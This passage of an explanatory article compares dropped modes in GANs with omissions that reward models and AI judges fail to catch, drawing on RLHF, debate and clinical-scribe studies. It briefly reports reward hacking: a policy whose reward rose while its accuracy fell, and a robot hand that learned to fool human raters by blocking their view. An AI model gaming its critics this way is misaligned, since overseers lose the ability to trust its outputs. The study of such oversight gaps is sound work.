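# Do learned critics miss what a model leaves out? Dropped modes in GANs and omissions in AI oversight

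## What are learned critics, and what can a model leave out?

A learned critic is a machine-learning model that judges another model's output, either to train that model or to check it. The oldest kind relevant here is the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a system for producing images and other data. The discriminator estimates whether a given image is real or generated. Developers also use two newer kinds with chatbots. A reward model scores an answer, and developers train the chatbot to raise that score. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or find faults in it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do much the same job under different names, since both measure the quality of generated content. A footnote there relates the GAN discriminator to them because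 it also supplies a training signal computed by a model.

A well-documented weakness of GANs is that the generator, which makes the images, often stops producing whole kinds of data, and the discriminator does not prevent this. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem et al., 2018) shows a GAN trained on handwritten digits whose samples look realistic but include only some of the ten digits. Reward models and AI judges now help oversee systems that write software and medical records. If these models and judges miss similar omissions, the people relying on them may not find out.

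### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* as a contest between two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the training data. They compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

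Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. On the discriminator's turn, the training program takes a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator to assign higher probabilities to the real pictures and lower ones to the generated pictures. On the generator's turn, the program makes new pictures from new noise, runs them through the discriminator, and adjusts the generator in the direction that would have raised their probability of being real. The generator never receives a real picture. It learns about faces only through the discriminator's probabilities, so if a gap in what it generates doesn't lower those probabilities, nothing else in the training will close the gap.

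Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity and ideal training, the generator comes to reproduce the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator can then do no better than chance. They also warned that a generator trained too long against an out-of-date discriminator may map many different noise inputs to the same output, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario".

### Reward models and AI judges

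Researchers train language models with critics for a different reason. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several model-written answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the learning algorithm made high-scoring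 answers more likely. Researchers call the model trained in this last step the policy.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

A reward model is usually a language model with one small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one, and only the difference between them counts. Adding ten points to every score would not change the model's predictions. The score measures only how answers compare, so no point on the scale marks an answer as complete or good enough.

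The comparisons are also limited to what people can see, and the answers they rank come mostly from the model itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a case in which people watched flat renderings of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object. The two movements looked alike on a flat screen, so people could not distinguish them in their feedback.

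An AI judge needs no special training for the task. A developer writes instructions, pastes in one or more answers, and asks a language model for a verdict. With one widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the judge compares two assistants on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then names the better one or declares a tie. Some developers instead give the judge a rubric, a list of points that an answer should contain, which it checks one by one. Developers use AI judges mostly because they are cheaper than people. Lambert puts a human comparison at around a dollar or more and an AI comparison at less than a cent. Developers use the verdicts to evaluate finished models and, increasingly, to train new ones, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

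Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise but little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of examples, but bias doesn't, and a policy in training can learn to exploit it.

### Setting one AI against another

Adversarial oversight tries to make a weak judge harder to fool by having one AI produce an answer and another argue against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known form in *AI safety via debate*, where two agents take turns making short statements and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge who would never have found a flaw alone can recognize it once an opponent points it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly contrasts judging an answer in isolation with judging it after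 an opponent has brought out information that bears on whether it is right.

A simpler version keeps the fault-finder but drops the exchange. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to describe the problems in another model's code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, so the number of faults a critic finds means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of faultless outputs it flags.

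In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) built the full arrangement at Google DeepMind. One model solves a mathematics problem as "Alice" and writes a short critique of the solution as "Bob". A weaker, frozen model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remainder, before any penalties for format or length.

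This setup resembles a GAN in that two players compete and each one's gain is the other's loss. It also resembles a GAN in scale, as do reward models and AI judges, because each of these critics in its basic form judges one output at a time or compares two.

### Precision and recall

People want a generative model's outputs to be realistic and to cover the real data, but judging outputs one at a time measures only realism. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) clearly distinguishes the two goals. Precision is the share of generated images that are realistic, estimated by checking whether each one falls within the range of the real images. Recall is the share of the real data that the generator covers, estimated by checking whether the generator could have produced each real image.

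A model can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues restricted StyleGAN, a generator of human faces, to a narrow part of its range. The faces were high in quality but very similar in colour, pose and background, so precision was high and recall low. Other settings produced varied faces, nearly all of them poor. A single overall score can rate two such models about equally, which is why Sajjadi and colleagues introduced the two measures to the field.

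A mode is a kind of output that has substantial probability in the target distribution, and a dropped mode is one that the model almost never produces. Li and Malik (2018) point out in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that dropping modes can make a model look better than it is. A model with little capacity can reach high precision by using all of it on a few modes and leaving out the rest of the data. People can't detect this by looking through the samples, because nobody can remember a large dataset well enough to notice which parts of it never appear.

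Precision and recall also apply within a single document. A summary's precision is the share of its statements that are true, and its recall is the share of the facts it should include that it does include. Low recall here means that part of a document is missing, rather than a whole kind of document.

### Two ways to leave something out

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which draft the note for a patient's record from the conversation between clinician and patient. The usual automatic check is an AI judge that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a census of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, of which 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. This is a commission, meaning wrong or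 unsupported content in the note. The largest group of failures, however, concerned allergies and medication, which the notes recorded wrongly or left out.

An omission is content that one particular output should contain but does not. For example, a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out. A judge with the transcript has the information it needs to catch this, because the allergy is in the transcript but not in the note.

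Now suppose instead that the scribe produces no note whenever the patient speaks through an interpreter, but every note it does produce is accurate and complete. A judge that reads the notes one at a time will correctly pass them all. The missing notes are a dropped mode, which the judge can't detect however carefully it reads each note. To detect it, someone has to compare the whole set of notes with the list of appointments.

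A dropped mode can be subtler than an empty file. For the same consultation, a clinician might accept a note organized by medical problem or one that follows the order of the conversation. A scribe that always writes the first kind has dropped the second, again without a fault in any single note. Whether this is a problem depends on the target distribution, since a mode counts as dropped only if the target contains it. RLHF, for example, is partly meant to remove some answers, such as abusive ones.

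Deciding what counts as an omission also requires a standard. Fox and colleagues test whether facts established in the transcript appear in the note, and they acknowledge that this is stricter than good clinical practice, because a concise note may properly leave some facts out. A note should include an allergy and can usually leave out a remark about the patient's weekend, but many facts are harder to judge.

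The two failures can overlap. A scribe that never records allergies has dropped every note that mentions an allergy, and it has left a gap in each note that should have mentioned one. A judge could catch the omission from a single consultation, but in the interpreter case the absence leaves no gap in anything the judge reads. Even with the evidence at hand, a judge may miss an omission. Fox and colleagues find AI judges far weaker on omissions than on added or altered content.

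### Why the critic's gaps matter

A critic that only inspects finished work does limited damage when it misses a fault, but one that supplies the reward also influences what the policy learns. Training makes flagged faults rarer because they lower the policy's reward, but it doesn't penalize the faults the critic misses. These persist, and they may spread if they happen to occur alongside something the critic scores highly.

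Kenton and colleagues could observe the second half of this because mathematics problems have answer keys. When they trained the policy against the judge alone, without Bob, its reward kept rising while its answers and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. With Bob's critiques, the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without them, and fell much less with further training. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. The experiment establishes the mechanism for wrong answers but leaves open how far it applies to omissions. A medical note has no answer key that would reveal when reward and quality diverge.

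Researchers have spent more than a decade explaining why GANs drop modes, building tests to detect it and trying repairs. The question is whether their findings also predict how reward models, AI judges and opposing AIs behave, and where the comparison fails. If the comparison holds, people who oversee language models could use the explanations and perhaps the repairs.

The comparison between GANs and AI oversight may not hold, because their critics are trained differently. A discriminator keeps training on fresh real data as the generator changes. A reward model learns from ranked answers, most of them written by a model, and normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it, although developers can collect new comparisons and train a replacement. An AI judge may be given no examples of good work.

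Omissions weaken the comparison further. A discriminator should easily reject a generated face with no nose, because real faces have noses. But a note that omits a patient's allergy looks like thousands of good notes about patients who have none. A critic can detect the omission only by checking the note against the transcript of that consultation.

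## Why does a GAN discriminator fail to penalize dropped modes?

An ideal discriminator reacts when the generator stops making a whole kind of image, because it trains on real data throughout. The failure to penalize dropped modes comes partly from how the discriminator's scores reach the generator and partly from the limits of the networks people can build and train.

### The objective and the ideal discriminator

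Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single quantity, which the discriminator D tries to raise and the generator G tries to lower:

V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

Here D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real, and E_real and E_G are averages over real and generated images. The logarithm is close to zero for numbers near 1 and very negative for numbers near 0, so V is highest when real images score near 1 and generated images score near 0.

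For a given generator, the best possible discriminator follows from a short calculation. Let P_real(x) and P_G(x) be the probabilities of image x in the real data and in the generator's output. The image contributes P_real(x) log D(x) + P_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and this expression is largest at

D*(x) = P_real(x) / (P_real(x) + P_G(x)).

The ideal discriminator, D*, outputs 0.5 for an image that is equally common in the real data and the generator's output, and 1 for a real image that the generator never makes. With D* in place, the GAN objective V equals a constant plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The divergence is zero when they are identical and log 2, or 0.693 nats (units of the natural logarithm), when they have nothing in common. So, in theory, a generator that minimizes V against an ideal discriminator must match the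 data distribution.

Suppose the real data are the ten handwritten digits in equal numbers. The generator never makes a 7, but it makes the other nine digits perfectly and equally often. Each of those nine accounts for 1/10 of the real images and 1/9 of the generated ones, so D* is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.111) = 0.474 on all of them, and it is 1 on a 7. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.036 nats, or about 5% of its maximum. Someone who used D* to guess whether an image was real would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

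When the generator misses a tenth of the data, the ideal discriminator's scores barely change, and they change even less for rarer modes. If the missing mode makes up 1% of the data, D* is 0.497 on everything else and the divergence is 0.0035 nats.

### No generated sample carries the signal back

The discriminator's score of 1 on a 7 is the clearest sign of the gap, but the generator's updates never use that score. Each update follows only the small changes that would raise the scores of generated images, and in the example every generated image scores 0.474. Because the generator copies the other nine digits perfectly, a slightly different 3 also scores 0.474, so no small change helps. The generator could move toward 7s only if it produced an image at or near a 7, and it produces none.

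This is consistent with the proof that an ideally trained generator reproduces the data, because the proof assumes that training can directly change the probability of every possible image, including images the generator never makes. Under that assumption, a score of 1 for 7s would strongly push the generator to start making them. An actual generator is a network whose parameters change only in response to its own samples, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their guarantees do not cover such a network.

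Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced missing modes to this lack of nearby samples, combined with the trained discriminator's ability to separate real from generated images almost perfectly. It can do this because realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and generated images nearly always fall slightly outside that part. The discriminator then scores generated images close to 0 and nearly all real images close to 1, whether or not the generator covers their kind, so the contrast between 0.474 and 1 that marked the missing 7 disappears.

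The paper illustrates the result with one large mode and one small one. For most noise inputs, the discriminator's gradient pushes the generator's sample toward the large mode. Only samples already very close to the small mode are pushed toward it, and the generator may produce few or none of these.

A discriminator can still reveal dropped modes if someone runs it on real images held back from training. Che and colleagues did this with a separate discriminator that played no part in training the generator. They added noise to its inputs so that it could not separate real from generated images perfectly. A score close to 1 on a held-back image meant that the generator made almost nothing like it. Ordinary GAN training never uses these scores to update the generator.

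### How much variety does it take to fool a finite network?

D* can be any function at all, whereas a real discriminator is a network with some number p of adjustable parameters. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what such a network can detect. They defined the neural net distance between two distributions. In its simplest form, one takes every discriminator of a given architecture, computes its average score on each distribution, and keeps the largest difference:

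d(P_real, P_G) = max over D of | E_real[D(x)] − E_G[D(x)] |

The Jensen-Shannon result assumes an unlimited discriminator and unlimited data, so Arora and colleagues argued that GAN training instead minimizes a distance that depends on the discriminator's architecture. If this distance between the real and generated distributions is ε, the average output of any discriminator with that architecture differs by at most ε between them.

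The neural net distance can be small even when the generator has very little variety. Arora and colleagues proved that if a generator outputs only a fixed set of about p log p / ε² images, drawn at random from the real distribution and each output equally often, then with high probability it comes within ε of fooling every discriminator with p parameters. The formula leaves out constants and a weak dependence on ε inside the logarithm.

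The proof resembles the reasoning behind opinion polls:

1. Take one discriminator. Its average score on m random real images is probably close to its average on all real images, and the chance of an error larger than ε falls roughly as exp(−ε²m).
2. There are infinitely many discriminators, but two with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores. A finite grid of parameter settings can therefore stand in for all of them. The number of grid points grows roughly as exp(p log p).
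3. The chance that the sample misleads any discriminator on the grid is at most the number of grid points times the chance for each one. This product becomes tiny once ε²m is larger than p log p by a constant factor, which gives the number of images needed.

More real data does not help the discriminator, because its size limits what it can detect. The proof holds even if the discriminator can compare the generator's small collection with any number of fresh real images. Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of about p log p / ε² simple generators can form an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image. Neither network could gain more than a little by changing, so little would push training out of such a state if it got there.

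The theorem only partly explains the missing 7s. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1.4 billion images, and a random collection of that size would include all ten digits in nearly the right proportions. If a generator left out 7s, a discriminator that output 1 for a 7 and 0 for any other digit would average 0.1 on the real data and 0 on the generated data. A small network can easily detect that difference.

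The theorem matters more when the data have very many modes, each very rare. Arora and colleagues point out that the number of modes could grow exponentially with the data's dimension. If a generator drops a mode of probability δ and spreads that probability over the rest, a discriminator's average output changes by at most δ, however large the discriminator is.

The theorem also shows only that a low-variety generator can fool the discriminator, not that training produces one. Later researchers did find limited variety in trained GANs, using a test based on the birthday paradox. Other evidence suggests that discriminator size matters in practice. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues built a dataset with 1,000 modes by combining three handwritten digits in each image. A standard GAN covered about 31 modes on average when its discriminator was a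 quarter of the generator's size, and about 628 when the discriminator was half the generator's size, though results varied a lot between runs.

### Richer discriminators and their price

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) showed that if the neural net distance between the generated and target distributions is exactly zero, the two are identical. This holds even when each discriminator is a single artificial neuron.

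If every single-neuron discriminator has the same average score on the real and the generated data, then so does every weighted sum of such neurons. Sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function, so every continuous function has the same average on both distributions, which means the distributions are identical.

This is consistent with the small-support theorem, which concerns distances that are small but not zero. Training never gets the distance to exactly zero, and Zhang and colleagues found that a small distance guarantees less as the data gain dimensions. For one common type of neuron, a neural net distance of s ensures only that a stricter, standard distance is at most about s^(2/(d+3)), where d is the number of dimensions and constants are left out. With s = 0.01, the bound is about 0.16 for points on a plane. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072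 dimensions, the bound is 0.997, so a small neural net distance guarantees almost nothing.

Making the discriminator much bigger would give a stricter distance but would not reliably fix the problem, because the discriminator is trained on only a finite sample of the real distribution. With unlimited capacity, it could memorize the training images and reject everything else. Arora and colleagues showed that a generator that matched the real distribution perfectly would then be at the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence from the training set, while one that copied the training images would have a divergence of zero.

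Zhang and colleagues call this the discrimination-generalization trade-off. The set of discriminators must be large enough to tell different distributions apart, yet small enough that success on the training set carries over to the full distribution. Their bound on the generalization error depends on how well the discriminators could fit random labels, a standard measure of the ability to memorize. Neural networks do fairly well on both counts, which helps explain why GANs work. But limiting the set of discriminators to prevent memorization also lets missing modes go undetected. The trade-off remains part of the standard theory, and the GAN chapter of Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has a section on finite samples and neural distances.

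### Scoring one sample at a time

A discriminator in its basic form scores one image at a time, so the score can't depend on what else the generator made. A perfect 3 gets the same score whether the other 63 images in its batch are varied digits or exact copies of it. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) identifies this as a cause of collapse. Nothing in the separate scores pushes the generator's outputs apart, so they can all move toward whichever point the discriminator currently scores as most real.

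Once the generator's outputs have merged, the next updates do not separate them. The discriminator learns that the merged image is fake and scores it lower, but because the outputs are identical, they all receive the same correction and move together.

For a fixed discriminator, the generator's objective is an average of scores given to each sample separately, so the generator maximizes it by producing only the highest-scoring sample. Metz and colleagues note that the best generator against any fixed discriminator therefore produces a single point, and each ordinary generator update is a partial collapse toward that point.

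In the ten-digit example, suppose training froze D* at 0.474 on nine digits and 1 on the missing 7, and the generator could jump to any image. The generator's best move would be to make only 7s, which would recover the missing mode but drop the other nine.

Only retraining the discriminator counteracts this. After the jump, every generated image is a 7, so the updated D* falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09 on 7s and rises to 1 on all other digits. A discriminator that keeps learning lowers its score wherever the generator produces too much. Its scores for single images then reflect the whole set of outputs, but only after the generator has changed.

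### Forgetting and going round in circles

When the discriminator's correction comes late, the generator can keep moving between modes without ever covering them all. Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator produced significant numbers of points in only one cluster at a time, moved to another when the discriminator caught up, and kept rotating around the circle. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where two players who keep adjusting to each other's last move never settle. When they changed the generator's update to take account of the discriminator's next few moves, the generator spread over all eight clusters. The generator was therefore large enough to cover the data, but ordinary training had kept it from doing so.

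Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, studied the discriminator's role in this cycle. Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one. A discriminator trains only on the generator's current output, so it faces a series of different tasks as the generator changes. In their version of the eight-cluster experiment, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified as real the fake points the generator had made at step 3,000. The discriminator could then send the generator back to a region the generator had already left.

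Collapse also makes the forgetting worse. When all the fakes are in one small region, the discriminator can separate them from distant real data without learning much about that data. It gives higher scores to almost anything far from the current fakes, real or not, so the fakes all move in roughly the same direction and stay together.

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) independently proposed that forgetting lets a collapsed generator return to old modes, and *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (2021) starts from the same idea. But the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the network and the data. Thanh-Tung and Tran found it severe in simple networks trained on handwritten digits and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a varied set of small photographs. The same kind of convolutional network forgot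 much less when trained on photographs of faces, and it produced recognizable faces.

Cycling can happen without forgetting. Arora and colleagues constructed a toy game with three real points on a circle and a generator that can place three points anywhere on it, so it can match them exactly. In each round, the discriminator moves to its best position against the current generator, and then the generator moves to its best position against the discriminator. If the generator's points start out together, they stay together forever and jump from one real point to another, even though neither player is poorly trained.

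### Does reverse KL divergence explain it?

A popular explanation attributes this failure to the GAN objective itself. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and its value depends on their order. The forward version, KL(P_real ‖ P_G), averages log(P_real/P_G) over the real data. If the generator never makes a 7, the 7s in the data contribute an infinite penalty. The reverse version, KL(P_G ‖ P_real), averages log(P_G/P_real) over the generator's output, which contains no 7s. This version penalizes unrealistic images heavily and missing ones lightly.

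GANs are linked to the reverse KL divergence because few people train the generator on the original objective. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images so confidently that log(1 − D(x)) is nearly flat, and the generator gets almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximize log D(x) instead. Li and Malik cite Arjovsky and Bottou's result that, with an ideal discriminator, this variant minimizes the reverse KL divergence minus a bounded quantity. Li and Malik include the reverse KL divergence and the discriminator's limited capacity among the likely causes of dropped modes.

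Goodfellow disputed the explanation in 2016. He pointed out that GANs trained to minimize an approximation of the forward KL divergence also produce few modes, and Metz and colleagues also noted poor coverage under that objective. He further argued that the reverse KL divergence favours covering as many modes as the generator can fit, whereas GANs often cover fewer.

The ten digits illustrate the second objection. The table assumes that the generator makes each covered digit perfectly and equally often.

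| Digits covered | D* on covered digits | Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | Reverse KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.474 | 0.036 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.526 | 2.303 |

Both divergences fall with every digit added, so a generator that could make all ten digits and truly minimized the reverse KL divergence would make all ten. The explanation works better for a generator too small to make every digit well, because making poor 7s may then raise the divergence more than leaving 7s out.

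*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (Yazici, Foo and colleagues, 2020) tested this by keeping the log D(x) objective and removing most of the randomness from training. It used 12,800 real images, a fixed list of 12,800 noise inputs instead of new noise at every step, and large batches of 3,200 images. To check for dropped modes, it sampled real images and measured the distance from each to the most similar generated image. On CIFAR-10, the average difference per pixel was 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 255, so nearly every real image had a close match. The difference rose to 29.5 with batches of 50, and to 32.2 with large batches but random noise added to the inputs.

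The objective was the same in all three cases, so it alone can't have made the generator drop modes. This is strong evidence against the reverse KL explanation in its simple form. However, the generator with good coverage had largely memorized its training images, and Yazici and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering the data and producing new images. Their result therefore doesn't show that larger batches alone would fix mode dropping in a useful GAN.

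In this experiment, the generator covered nearly all the modes even though the discriminator still scored images one at a time and the generator still learned only from its own samples. The causes described earlier therefore allow a generator to drop modes but don't force it to, and whether it does depends on how training proceeds.

### Which causes apply to other critics?

Some of these causes are specific to GANs. Forgetting happens only when a critic keeps training on a changing stream of fakes, and endless cycling happens only when two models keep responding to each other. The near-perfect separation that Che and colleagues described arises because the discriminator's task is to tell real from fake. The reverse KL argument depends on the formula of the GAN objective, and it explains little even for GANs.

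Other models trained on a critic's scores can also have difficulty reaching a missing mode. A GAN generator follows the slope of the discriminator's score at each sample, while other training methods may use only the score itself. In either case, a model that learns solely from scores on its own outputs gets no direct information about outputs it never produces. Even if the critic would score a missing kind of output very highly, that score would not affect training until the model happened to produce such an output.

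Any critic that scores outputs one at a time can give a repetitive set of outputs the same average score as a varied one. The small-support theorem also applies to critics outside GANs, because its proof requires only that the critic have a limited number of parameters and that its scores change smoothly as those parameters change.

A fixed critic is even easier to fool, because a single output is enough if it scores at least as well as the average real example. The theorem requires many different images because the generator must fool every discriminator of a given size at once. Unlike a fixed critic, a GAN discriminator keeps training and would eventually score that single output lower.

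## Do reward models also fail to penalize answers a policy never gives?

Reward models share this failure because, like discriminators, they score only the outputs that the model in training produces. The model therefore receives no penalty for leaving out a kind of output entirely. Reward models have a further disadvantage, because their training data may contain no examples of the missing kind of output, whereas a discriminator at least trains on real examples of a missing mode.

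The table compares the two critics in their basic forms.

| | GAN discriminator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Real samples and the generator's samples | Comparisons, mostly between model-written answers |
| Retraining during the run | Continual | Usually none |
| What it scores | One sample at a time | One answer at a time |
| How the score reaches the model | As a slope, which shows how to change each sample | As a single number for each answer |

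### What each critic can learn about a missing mode

Suppose a chatbot answers every request for a poem with rhymed verse, although many people would be just as happy with free verse. If the generator in a GAN did the same, the discriminator would still see free verse in the training data and would learn to score it as clearly real, as the ideal discriminator did with the missing 7s. The discriminator would then have information about the missing free verse, even though the generator's updates would not use it.

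In the standard method, a reward model learns from people's rankings of answers that a model wrote. If all the poems they compare rhyme, the rankings give no information about how people would judge free verse. The reward model would still score a free-verse poem. The score might be sensible, since a reward model usually starts out as a language model trained on plenty of poetry, but it wouldn't be based on any human ranking of free verse. Developers can reduce the problem by adding answers from people or other models to the comparisons.

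The policy also gets less information from the score than a GAN generator does. A generator follows the slope of the discriminator's score, but text is made of separate words, so there is no such slope to follow. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the policy writes free verse once in 10,000 tries, a free-verse poem will appear in about one of every 625 groups of 16. In the other groups, the score the reward model would have given a free-verse poem has no effect on the policy.

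A fixed reward model also doesn't penalize the policy for repetition, since it gives every copy of a good poem the same score. Some developers change this by computing rewards over whole sets of answers, but this isn't standard practice.

### How the loop reinforces itself

When a policy seldom writes free verse, raters have few chances to compare free verse with other poems. The reward model therefore learns mainly to rank rhymed poems against each other, and training against it makes the policy better at writing rhymed poems. If the developers then collect new comparisons, the poems come from a policy that writes even less free verse.

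Retraining a reward model therefore does less for variety than retraining a discriminator. New comparisons can correct the scores of answers the policy now gives, but they don't bring back answers it has stopped giving. Retraining a discriminator uses fresh real data, which still contains every mode.

A similar loop can occur within a single round of training. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models' samples more varied, describes how feedback becomes less useful once a policy's answers to a prompt are alike. The rewards then only distinguish between variants of one solution, and the policy stops improving because it no longer produces other solutions.

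### What an ideally trained policy looks like

Poor exploration is only part of the problem. The training objective might leave a policy with very little variety even if the policy could try every answer and the reward model scored each one correctly.

Developers rarely maximize the reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so that the policy keeps writing fluent text. For a given prompt, the quantity to maximize is

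J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, E_π is an average over the policy's answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple formula, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof:

1. Written out in full, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers, so J(π) is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
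2. Define a new distribution π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
3. Put this expression for r(y) into the first step. The reference policy cancels, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The policy has no influence on Z, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. J is therefore highest when π equals π\*, or

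π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined what this formula implies for variety. For any two answers, Z cancels and the ratio of their probabilities is

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

A difference in reward turns into an exponential difference in probability. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, with rewards 0.1 apart, and ignore all others:

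| β | How many times likelier the better-scored answer becomes | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% to 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% to 27% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% to 12% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% to 0.7% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | practically 100% to 0% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that strength, an optimal policy would never give the second answer, even if people found it almost as good as the first.

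Equal rewards don't restore variety, because the exponential factor is then 1 and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by a familiar correct method 49.5% of the time, by an unusual correct method 0.5% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If both correct methods earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0 and β is small, the best policy uses the familiar method 99% of the time and the unusual one 1% of the time. Someone who sampled 16 solutions from it would have about a 15% chance of seeing the unusual method. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same neglect of rare but correct solutions when models are trained on reasoning problems.

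A rare answer needs a higher reward than a common one to become equally likely. With β = 0.05, an answer that starts out 100 times less likely than another needs an extra reward of 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a task with two correct answers. It received a reward of 1 for either "1" or "2" in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across many settings and random seeds, in all but one of the runs with the ordinary KL penalty, the model came to produce only one number, usually the "1" that the original model already favoured. Under the formula, the original ratio should have persisted, so actual training, which learns from limited samples, seems to have narrowed the answers further.

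This failure differs from the one in GANs. An ideally trained GAN reproduces the distribution of its training data, so a dropped mode means that training fell short. The objective in KL-regularized reinforcement learning has no term for the range of answers people would give, so successful training can itself remove most of a policy's variety, even when every score is correct.

### Is the KL penalty to blame?

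Researchers disagree about the role of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the reverse KL divergence, much as the popular explanation for GANs did. According to the paper, the forward KL divergence would make the policy cover every mode of the target, but computing it would require samples from the target, and ordinary reinforcement learning has samples only from the policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that the direction matters mainly when a model is too limited to match its target. A language model is flexible enough to come close to its target with either direction, as Goodfellow argued about GAN generators. A policy that covered every mode of π\* would still have little variety if π\* itself gave 99.3% of its probability to one answer. This seems the stronger position because it traces the lack of variety to the target, which stays the same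 however the policy approaches it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy can produce, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak, because an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ satisfies it even though no user will ever receive that answer.

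*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the reward term itself. A policy maximizes that term alone by giving only the top-scoring answer, as a generator would against a fixed discriminator, and the penalty only counteracts this. Some developers have dropped the penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a training run for the language model OLMo-2-7B with β, the penalty's weight, set to 0.

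### Why equally good answers get unequal scores

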